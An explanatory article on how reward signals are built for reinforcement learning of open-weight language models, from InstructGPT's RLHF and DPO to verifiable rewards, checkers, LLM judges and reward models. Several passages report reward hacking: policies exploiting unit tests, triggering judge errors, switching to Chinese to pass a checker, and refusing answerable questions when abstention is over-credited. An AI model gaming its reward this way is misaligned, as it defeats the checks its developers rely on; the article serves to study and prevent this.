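# Reward Signals and Training Pipelines in Reinforcement Learning of Open-Weight Language Models

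## What was the original human-feedback pipeline?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, anyone can download and run. Its developer may or may not also publish the training data and code. Before release, most of these models go through several kinds of training. One of the later kinds is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and the scores are used to adjust the model. In the years after 2022, the scores came mostly from a second model trained on human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF made ChatGPT possible, and for a while the term was used for the whole process of turning a raw language model into a usable one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, describes it as one part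 of a longer process.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the log-probability of the answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

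A base model has learned only to predict the next token, mostly from web text, so it continues a prompt rather than replying to it. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a description of the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned version of the same base model, answers in two sentences and stops. The usual first step in tuning a base model to answer this way is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. The result is an instruction-tuned model.

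Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own answers, so it needs no example answers to copy. The model being trained, called the policy, samples an answer to a prompt. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A scorer assigns the rollout a number, called the reward. The training algorithm compares the reward with a baseline, then raises the probabilities of tokens in rollouts that scored above the baseline and lowers them in rollouts that scored below it. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

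RLHF differs from older uses of reinforcement learning. A thermostat that learns when to switch on a heater, for example, starts by flipping the switch at random and takes many actions in a row, each of which changes the temperature it must respond to next. In RLHF, as Lambert explains, the policy starts as a capable language model, and the episode ends after one action, which is a whole answer. The designers also choose the reward, because they train the model that produces it.

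### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI researchers set the pattern in early 2022 with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They started from GPT-3, a family of base models with up to 175 billion parameters, and produced instruction-following models called InstructGPT. OpenAI offered these models through its paid interface but did not release the weights. About 40 contractors supplied the human input and wrote some of the prompts. The other prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version on OpenAI's website.

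The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers, called demonstrations, for 12,725 training prompts, which later summaries round to 10,000. The models began to overfit on validation loss after one pass through this data, but further passes still improved human ratings, so the team trained for sixteen.

In the second step, the team trained a reward model. For each of 33,207 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, most of them sampled from the SFT models. Each ranking gave many comparisons, from 6 pairs for four answers to 36 for nine, so there were roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with its last layer replaced so that it output a single number for a prompt and an answer, instead of token probabilities.

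To get from rankings to numbers, Ouyang and colleagues used a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r the score. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73: a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the contractor made,

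loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If the contractor picked A, the loss is 0.31. If the contractor picked B, which the model had given a 27% chance, the loss is 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so their zero point is arbitrary, and the team shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

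The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' judgments predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy. The reward models therefore matched the contractors about as often as the contractors matched each other, which left plenty of room for error on any single answer. Most comparisons were also judged by only one contractor. Ouyang and colleagues said clearly that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of paid labellers working under OpenAI's instructions, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

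The third step was reinforcement learning proper, on 31,144 customer prompts with no human answers attached. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), and it kept four models in play:

- the policy, which wrote the answers and was the model in training;
- a frozen copy of the SFT model, which served as a reference;
- the reward model, also frozen, which scored each finished answer;
- a value model, a second 6-billion-parameter network that started as a copy of the reward model and learned to estimate how much reward to expect.

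The reference model was there for a penalty. From each score the team subtracted an amount that grew as the policy's answer became more probable under the policy than under the reference:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

In this formula, y is the answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives it, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the reference gives it, and β is the weight of the penalty, which was 0.02 in InstructGPT. The log-ratio averaged over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. If the reward model scores an answer at 2.0 and the log-ratios of its tokens sum to 12, the penalty is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the reward becomes 1.76. A sum of 12 means that the policy is about 160,000 times as likely as the reference to write that exact answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, this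 is an average increase of about 13% in the probability of each token. Another answer with a lower score of 1.9 and a summed log-ratio of 3 would get a higher reward, 1.84.

The value model then supplied the baseline. If it predicted 1.5 and the rollout earned 1.76, the advantage was roughly 0.26, and PPO made the rollout's tokens slightly more likely. "Proximal" refers to a cap on each step. With InstructGPT's setting of 0.2, pushing a token's probability more than about 20% past its value at sampling time brought no further gain in that update. The policy generated 256,000 rollouts over the whole run, about eight per prompt. Training required keeping four large networks in memory, a burden that a later algorithm, GRPO, reduced by removing the value model.

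Contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training.

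As a side effect, the PPO models got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team called this loss an "alignment tax". Mixing in next-token training on GPT-3's original data during PPO reversed most of it. Raising β instead sharply lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on two reading-comprehension tests.

### Why the penalty was there

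The reward model was trained on answers typical of the SFT models. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such answers, and the further it moves, the more the reward model has to extrapolate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives this as the main reason for the penalty, which keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty also keeps the answers varied; without it, the policy might settle on one high-scoring reply.

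*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), published by three OpenAI researchers the same year as InstructGPT, measured what happens when a policy is optimized against a reward model without enough restraint. Human labels for this experiment would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

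They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, with no training at all. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

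reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β, which is unrelated to the penalty weight, sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The reinforcement learning curve bends over more slowly and peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results when they then extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

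One sample used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy model ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it ranked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Individual prompts are noisy, so the rise and fall is clear only in an average over many of them. At 30,000 answers, for example, the same riddle produced a reply about potholes that both models scored highly.

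Bigger proxies had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. The team suggested that the decline likely comes from features that track quality only within the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better in that data, and the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, but the gold score at that distance stayed the same. The penalty only made the run settle earlier, much as stopping it by hand would have done, and the team set it to zero in their other experiments. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. The study is strong evidence for limiting how far a policy moves from its starting point when it is trained against a fixed reward model, but weak evidence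 that a penalty is the best way to do it. Many later pipelines dropped the penalty, particularly where a program checks the answer.

How far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before results worsen depends on how much data the reward model was trained on, a relationship Gao and colleagues could not reduce to a formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with open-weight models, using a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold standard and proxies built on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They proved, for a simplified setting, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy. In their experiments, with M from 600 to 300,000, the square-root-of-log curve fitted the peak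 gold scores closely, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

Taken literally, the formula implies that five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. It also implies that the KL allowance should grow only with the logarithm of the data, because a policy that diverges further is optimizing for the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested selection and reweighting of sampled answers, not a training run, and their gold model is a stand-in for human judges.

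### Llama 2

Meta brought the full pipeline to a widely used open-weight family in July 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 because samples from the fine-tuned model were often as good as what annotators wrote by hand. Meta focused instead on comparisons and collected 1,418,091. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was. The newsletter Interconnects later estimated, partly from rumour, that Meta probably spent $10–20 million or more on preference data.

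Meta changed the reward model in two respects. It used the strength of each preference by adding a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) − m)

The margin m was large for pairs in which annotators rated one response significantly better and small for near-ties. With a score gap of 1 and a margin of 1, the loss is 0.69, compared with 0.31 under the plain formula, so training keeps widening the gap.

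The larger change was to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Instructions for making a bomb may be very helpful to the person asking, and a single model trained on both kinds of judgement has to learn when each applies. PPO used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. At that threshold, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers. Meta kept the KL penalty, with β at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger. It said the penalty was there to stabilize training and to reduce reward hacking, in which answers get high scores from the reward model but low scores from people.

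Accuracy depended heavily on how different the two answers were. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they had marked one answer as significantly better, and on 54.7% of pairs where they could barely tell which was better. The average was 63.2%.

Meta produced five successive RLHF versions and used rejection sampling rather than PPO for most of them. In rejection sampling, the current model writes K answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model then trains on the selected answers as though they were human demonstrations. This method draws many answers per prompt from a fixed policy, whereas PPO draws one from a policy that changes after every step. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did the sampling, and the smaller models learned from its selected answers. At the end, Meta applied PPO to a model already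 trained with rejection sampling.

This narrows a model. The third version, for example, trained only on samples from the second and got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed the problem by adding the best samples from all earlier versions back to the training data.

Between versions, Meta collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers and retrained the reward models so that they stayed accurate on the text they had to score. Gao and colleagues had calculated that if a policy covers a distance d in k stages, with a new reward model at each, the final gold score should be higher by β · d · log k, assuming that the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up. Meta checked for over-optimization by tracking a second reward model trained on public data, and saw no divergence, which it tentatively attributed to the regular updates. Even so, its own reward models gave Llama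 2 a larger lead over ChatGPT than GPT-4 did as a judge. Human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and called 31.5% a tie.

### Llama 3 and direct preference optimization

By the time Meta trained Llama 3 there was a way to skip the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution on paper. The best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. Turning that around expresses the reward through the policy:

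r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x), the rescaling factor, is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves no reward model:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β · log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) )

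A is the preferred answer and B is the rejected one. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0, the implied preference for A is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of A by 3 and lowers that of B by 2, the gap scaled by β = 0.1 is 0.5, the implied preference rises to 62% and the loss falls to 0.47.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two models instead of PPO's four and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as PPO at sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue. DPO is also prone to over-optimization, and Aouad and colleagues cite later work that found the same rise and fall in output quality with methods of this kind.

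*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO with β at 0.1. Meta also tried PPO, but found that for its largest models DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. To keep training stable, Meta excluded formatting tokens from the loss, because they appear in both the preferred and rejected answers and the loss would push their probability up and down at once. It also added a small term that directly rewards the preferred answer's probability. Interconnects attributes the choice of DPO mostly to engineering simplicity in young teams, and said at the time that PPO-style methods could ultimately perform better.

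Meta still trained a reward model, but used it to select fine-tuning data. It trained the reward model on all its human comparisons and dropped the margin term, which had stopped helping as the data grew. For each prompt, the current model generated between 10 and 30 answers, and the one the reward model selected went into the next round of fine-tuning. Meta also used the reward model to filter the fine-tuning data, counting an example as high quality if its score fell in the top quarter. A Llama 3 model prompted to grade the same examples often gave different ratings, and Meta kept every example that either model rated as high quality. Meta no longer optimized the policy directly against the reward model's score, although later pipelines used scalar reward models in reinforcement learning again, alongside generative ones that write out their reasoning before giving a judgment.

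Meta ran DPO on the newest batches of human comparisons, so that the pairs resembled what the current model would write. For about a million synthetic programming dialogues, Meta ran each solution through a parser, a linter and unit tests, sent failures back to the model for another try, and added only the dialogues that passed every check to the fine-tuning data. Meta did not use the results of these checks as a reward.

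## Which rewards can a program compute?

In November 2024, a team that included Lambert described in *Tulu 3* how it trained Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, short programs checked the answers, and the results served as the reward. The team called this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Researchers had rewarded language models for correct answers before Tülu 3. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, lists several attempts from 2022 onwards, and credits Tülu 3 mainly with doing it while keeping the model's other abilities intact. The Tülu 3 team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The final name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), covers more, because a program can check many tasks that have no single right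 answer. For example, many different functions sort a list correctly, and one set of tests can check them all. Two months after Tülu 3, DeepSeek-R1 made RLVR the usual way to train open-weight models to reason.

### Tülu 3's reinforcement learning stage

Training still used PPO, and the reward had the same form as InstructGPT's, including the KL penalty, but a check replaced the reward model's score. An answer scored 10 if it passed and 0 if it failed. The final 8-billion-parameter model used β = 0.05, so a summed log-ratio of 12 subtracts 0.6, which leaves 9.4 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. An answer that reached the length limit before it ended got −10.

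The team assembled 29,946 prompts. Of these, 7,473 came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 7,500 came from MATH, a set of competition problems. For both, a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. The other 14,973 were ordinary instructions with a checkable constraint, and each type of constraint had its own checking function.

The gains were modest. At 8 billion parameters, GSM8K accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, MATH from 42.0% to 43.7%, and IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, from 81.1% to 82.4%. At 70 billion, GSM8K stayed at 93.5% and the other two rose by less than a point. The average over twelve benchmarks moved by 0.4 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. The smaller model's safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The team picked the final 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores, so those two gains are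 probably a little too high.

Over-optimization still occurred when a program replaced the reward model. When the team lowered β, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average score across all the benchmarks usually dropped even when the targeted skill improved. Adding a reward model's score to the result of the check made training noisier, so the team used the check alone in the final runs and used the reward model only to initialize PPO's value model.

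### Answers, tests and constraints

Later pipelines check many more kinds of task. NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, the published recipe for the reinforcement learning of its open-weight model Nemotron 3 Nano, trains on six at once:

| Task | What the check measures |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether the final answer is correct |
| Programming | How many unit tests the code passes |
| Multiple-choice science questions | Whether the chosen option matches the key |
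| Instruction following | Whether the answer satisfies the stated constraints |
| Office work with tools | Whether the agent completed the task |
| Structured output | Whether the output fits a given JSON schema |

Even a simple check of a math answer can involve several steps. Lambert's example is a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The policy can reason in any form, but it must put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that a program can easily find. The program extracts the contents, 77, and compares them with the stored answer. In practice, before comparing them, it removes differences that do not matter, such as spaces. It may compare the answers as strings, as numbers within some tolerance, or as expressions that a computer algebra system tries to prove equal.

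Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used checkers of this kind. Xin rewrote each of 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change its meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two of the checkers were configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In the library's default configuration, 93.0% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, rather than from hard mathematical notation.

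One checker also accepted wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%, which is sensible for rounded decimals. But an error of one falls within that tolerance once the true value reaches 10,000, so the checker accepted every off-by-one answer from that point up and none below it. Xin did not train a model with these checkers, and real answers will not contain the rewrites in equal proportions, so the audit is better evidence of where the errors are than of how much harm they do.

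*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on answers written by models. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers. Some of the rejected answers were equivalent only in context, like 0.5π for 90° in a geometry problem or 180 minutes for 3 hours. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40% of the correct answers.

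A program can check code by running it on tests. Lambert gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number, with tests for n = 0, 1 and 10. The strictest scoring gives 1 for passing all three tests and 0 otherwise, while partial credit would give two-thirds for passing two. NVIDIA used the strict version for the competition problems in Nemotron 3.5, its 2026 open-weight release. A program compiled the policy's C++ and ran it on each problem's tests, and only full credit earned a reward (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

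Tests tend to err in the opposite direction from answer matching, since a wrong program can pass if no test triggers its bug. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit of MBPP, a set of short Python problems. MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that a longer set of tests rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. In training, the original tests raised the measured reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Policies can also learn to exploit the tests, which does more damage.

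Constraint checks are the easiest to write. A program can count words or paragraphs, look for a required keyword, or validate a JSON file against its schema without a reference answer. These checks test only the constraint, so a nonsensical reply can pass a 200-word requirement if it has exactly 200 words. Tülu 3 reports over-optimization on its constraint prompts.

Plain matching against a reference works best when the possible answers are few and fixed, as in multiple-choice questions. It can also give graded scores. When Nemotron 3.5's video specialist tracks an object through a clip, a program scores how closely its boxes or points follow the true position, whether it correctly marks when the object is out of view, and whether the track is complete.

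### When a language model compares the answers

Exact matching becomes unreliable when answers are phrases, because a person may have several names and a correct answer may be in another language. Many developers then use an LLM judge, a language model that sees the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer and decides whether the two answers agree. Its task is much narrower than a reward model's because it does not have to solve the problem or rate the writing. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the judge to accept 5.656854249492381 when the reference is 4√2 and to reject −5 when the reference is 5.

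Training pipelines usually keep the program and add a judge for the cases it cannot settle. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains a model to research questions on the web, first applies rules for exact matches, numbers and sets, then sends only the unresolved cases to the judge. Other teams assign a checker to each dataset. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact matching for one set of factual questions, Math-Verify for mathematics, test cases for code, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as judge for trivia, medicine and science. The judge does not receive the policy's reasoning, so that reasoning cannot influence its verdict.

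NVIDIA used a language model as a judge even for mathematics when training Nemotron 3.5. It trained a reasoning specialist, whose skills it later passed on to the final model, on a mixture of 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% competitive programming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the mathematics and science answers with reference answers, while tests scored the code.

To measure what a judge adds, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B twice on the same mathematics problems, once with a rule-based checker alone and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter model reviewing every answer the checker rejected. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0 with the checker alone and 57.3 with the added review, which increased training time by 25.7%. On general science, where the checker rejected more than half of the correct answers, the gap was 3.6 points.

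The price is a different kind of mistake. Write ρ⁻ for the share of correct answers that a checker rejects and ρ⁺ for the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With a reward of 1 for acceptance, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the difference that training can learn from is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50, so it would have been a much worse choice on its own. An LLM verifier that reviews only the answers the rules reject can recover correct answers, but it may also accept some wrong ones.

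If the mistakes are random, a lower J should in theory mostly slow learning, and some policies tolerate many such mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the experimenters reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions (a J of 0.2), compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. LLM judges are prone to mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger, which are far more dangerous than random ones.

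### Format, language, length and abstention

A program has to find the final answer before it can check it, so most pipelines also reward correct formatting. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral required its reasoning model to put its reasoning between two markers, its mathematical answers in a box and its code in a marked block. A response that broke any of these rules received a reward of 0 and was not graded further, while one that followed them all received 0.1 and was then graded.

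*CAS* (2026), another search agent, uses a more graded scheme:

- a correct answer in valid format earns 1, and a correct answer in broken format 0.8;
- a wrong answer in valid format earns 0.2;
- a wrong answer in broken format earns 0.1 if it at least marks where the answer is, and otherwise 0.

Early in training, when almost every answer is wrong, the policy learns the format from small formatting rewards before it can solve any problems. These rewards have to stay small, or the policy could score well with well-formatted but wrong answers.

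Magistral's reward also covers length and language consistency, meaning whether the reasoning and the answer stay in one language. Checking only the answer does not discourage switching languages, because a numerical answer such as 77 is the same in any language. It may even encourage switching. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

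Length terms address the cost of long reasoning. The video specialist in Nemotron 3.5 answers multiple-choice questions about clips, and a correct answer keeps its full reward if the reasoning takes up to 1,024 tokens. From there to 4,096 tokens, a multiplier falls in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.95, where it stays. Reasoning of 2,560 tokens is exactly halfway along the slope:

multiplier = 1 − 0.05 × (2,560 − 1,024) / (4,096 − 1,024) = 0.975

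The answer keeps 97.5% of its reward. Even a very long correct answer earns far more than a short wrong one, which earns nothing, so the term only affects how correct answers rank against each other.

NVIDIA penalized a broken layout much more harshly. If a response did not contain exactly one properly closed block of reasoning, its task reward became 0 and its advantage, the number that sets the direction and strength of the update, became −5. GRPO, the training algorithm, compares each response with the others to the same prompt, here 16 in all. If all 16 scored 0, the zero reward alone would not penalize the malformed ones. In GRPO's standard formula, the lowest possible advantage in a group of 16 is about −3.9, which occurs when one response fails and the other 15 succeed equally. An advantage of −5 therefore discourages a malformed response more strongly than the standard formula could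 discourage any wrong answer.

Developers disagree about how to treat answers that hit the length limit. Tülu 3 penalized them heavily. NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano excludes them from the update, on the grounds that a truncated answer is little evidence of whether the reasoning was good. Gupta and Joshi found that excluding them helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

The last of these terms gives credit for answering "I don't know." If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess can only help, so the policy learns to guess. Suppose instead that "I don't know" earns 0.3. If the policy has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 on average, so abstaining is better. If it has a 60% chance, it should still answer. Answering is better whenever the chance of being right exceeds the credit. If the credit is too high, the policy will refuse questions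 it could have answered, and if it is too low, the term has no effect. Nemotron 3.5's chat training included this kind of abstention training, which NVIDIA carried over from the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### Partial credit for a small search agent

An all-or-nothing reward is also weak when the policy is rarely right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (September 2026), Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues tested three reward shapes on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with under a billion parameters. The policy answered questions by searching Wikipedia, reading the results and searching again. The training questions came from the MuSiQue dataset, and each requires two to four linked facts.

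The first reward was exact match, which is 1 if the answer is word for word the same as a reference and 0 otherwise. The second was token-F1, which measures the overlap in words. If the reference is "New York City" and the policy answers "New York", all of its words are right (a precision of 1) and it has two of the three it needed (a recall of 2/3). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

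Exact match would give this answer 0. F1 can also give too much credit, since "Kansas City" would score 0.4. The third reward was F1, except that an answer that shared no words with the reference still received 0.1 if it followed the format.

The team trained each version with three random seeds and tested all nine runs on seven sets of questions, using exact match as the measure. The untrained model averaged 0.092. After up to 180 training steps, the averages were:

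| Reward | Mean exact match | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.271 | 0.249–0.301 |
| F1 | 0.305 | 0.283–0.318 |
| F1 with format floor | 0.307 | 0.292–0.322 |

All three rewards roughly tripled the score, but exact match came last at every seed, even though the test measured exact match. The likely reason is again that rewards are compared within a group. The policy made five attempts per question. If all five were wrong, exact match scored them all 0 and the policy learned nothing from them, whereas F1 still scored near misses above answers that were far off. The team did not record how often all five were wrong, so this explanation is a hypothesis. On questions needing several facts, the runs trained on exact match did break off more of their attempts (22.8%) than those trained on F1 (12.7%) or F1 with the floor (5.0%).

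With only three seeds, exact match would come last every time in 1 of 27 such experiments even if the reward made no difference. Exact match may also just be slow to start, because in the one run that continued for a full pass through the data it reached 0.318, slightly ahead of F1 with the floor. Jayadas and colleagues also cite a study of models with 3 billion parameters or more in which plain F1 did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving answers. Partial credit looks worth trying when a small model almost never gets full marks, but the evidence does not support it as a general rule.

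### What a correct answer leaves unmeasured

All of these checks apply to the end of the rollout. A policy that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and the reward then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. For *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025), researchers read 100 correct responses by the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct from each of six benchmarks. On every benchmark, some of these responses relied on mistaken reasoning.

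Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether RLVR makes a model depend on its reasoning. For their first measure, they cut off the reasoning after each token, force the model to answer, and record how far the probability of its final answer differs from the probability with the full reasoning. If the model is 90% sure of its answer before it reasons and stays 90% sure throughout, the measure is zero and the reasoning made no difference. For the second measure, another model tries to answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. If it gives the same answer both times, the reasoning is complete enough to stand alone.

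Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved, but the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 and the second on 17. By the end, on 18 kinds of puzzle, the model's answer hardly depended on its reasoning. Where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had gained more than 50 points. The puzzles and the model are small, and models may be less able to skip the reasoning on harder problems.

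Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on good examples of reasoning before RLVR. The other was adding both measures to the reward, which improved the reasoning and maintained accuracy. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a similar attempt with vision-language models, giving credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. This helped keep the reasoning and the answer consistent, but training could still collapse onto shortcuts.

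Many requests have no final answer to check. Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for an explanation of opportunity cost, where a good reply has to be clear, accurate and complete enough for its reader. Nemotron 3.5's main reinforcement learning stage therefore mixed prompts that have a checkable answer with prompts that don't, and used verifiers to score some replies and a reward model to score others.

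## What kinds of trained reward model are still used?

When no program can check an answer, developers still train a model on comparisons between answers and use its scores as the reward. Some of these reward models output only a number, as InstructGPT's did in 2022. Others, called generative reward models (GenRMs), are language models that write out their reasoning about the answers before scoring them. NVIDIA moved from the first kind to the second during 2025. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 49-billion-parameter policy trained to raise its score from a 70-billion-parameter reward model of the first kind. Later that year, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano with a 235-billion-parameter GenRM.

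### Single-score models

The single-score design has hardly changed, and recent progress has come mostly from better data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes eight open-weight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The Skywork AI team found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, then the standard test, shared a base model or had very similar training data. Several groups had also tried changing the loss on one 27-billion-parameter reward model, but every variant did worse on average than the original.

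The team therefore collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and worked out which labels to trust. The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People labelled a small "gold" set. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, which was used to train the reward model. In each round, the team tested the reward model on the gold pairs and searched the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence. For each gold pair, the search returned eight similar pairs if the reward model gave the correct choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A gold pair with p = 0.6, for example, brought in four new pairs. Before the language models labelled a new pair, the team gave them similar pairs that people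 had already labelled.

The second stage was fully automated. If the first-stage reward model's ranking matched a pair's existing label, the pair was kept. Otherwise, language models judged it again. Another reward model, trained only on pairs that people had verified, filtered the data further. This left 26 million pairs.

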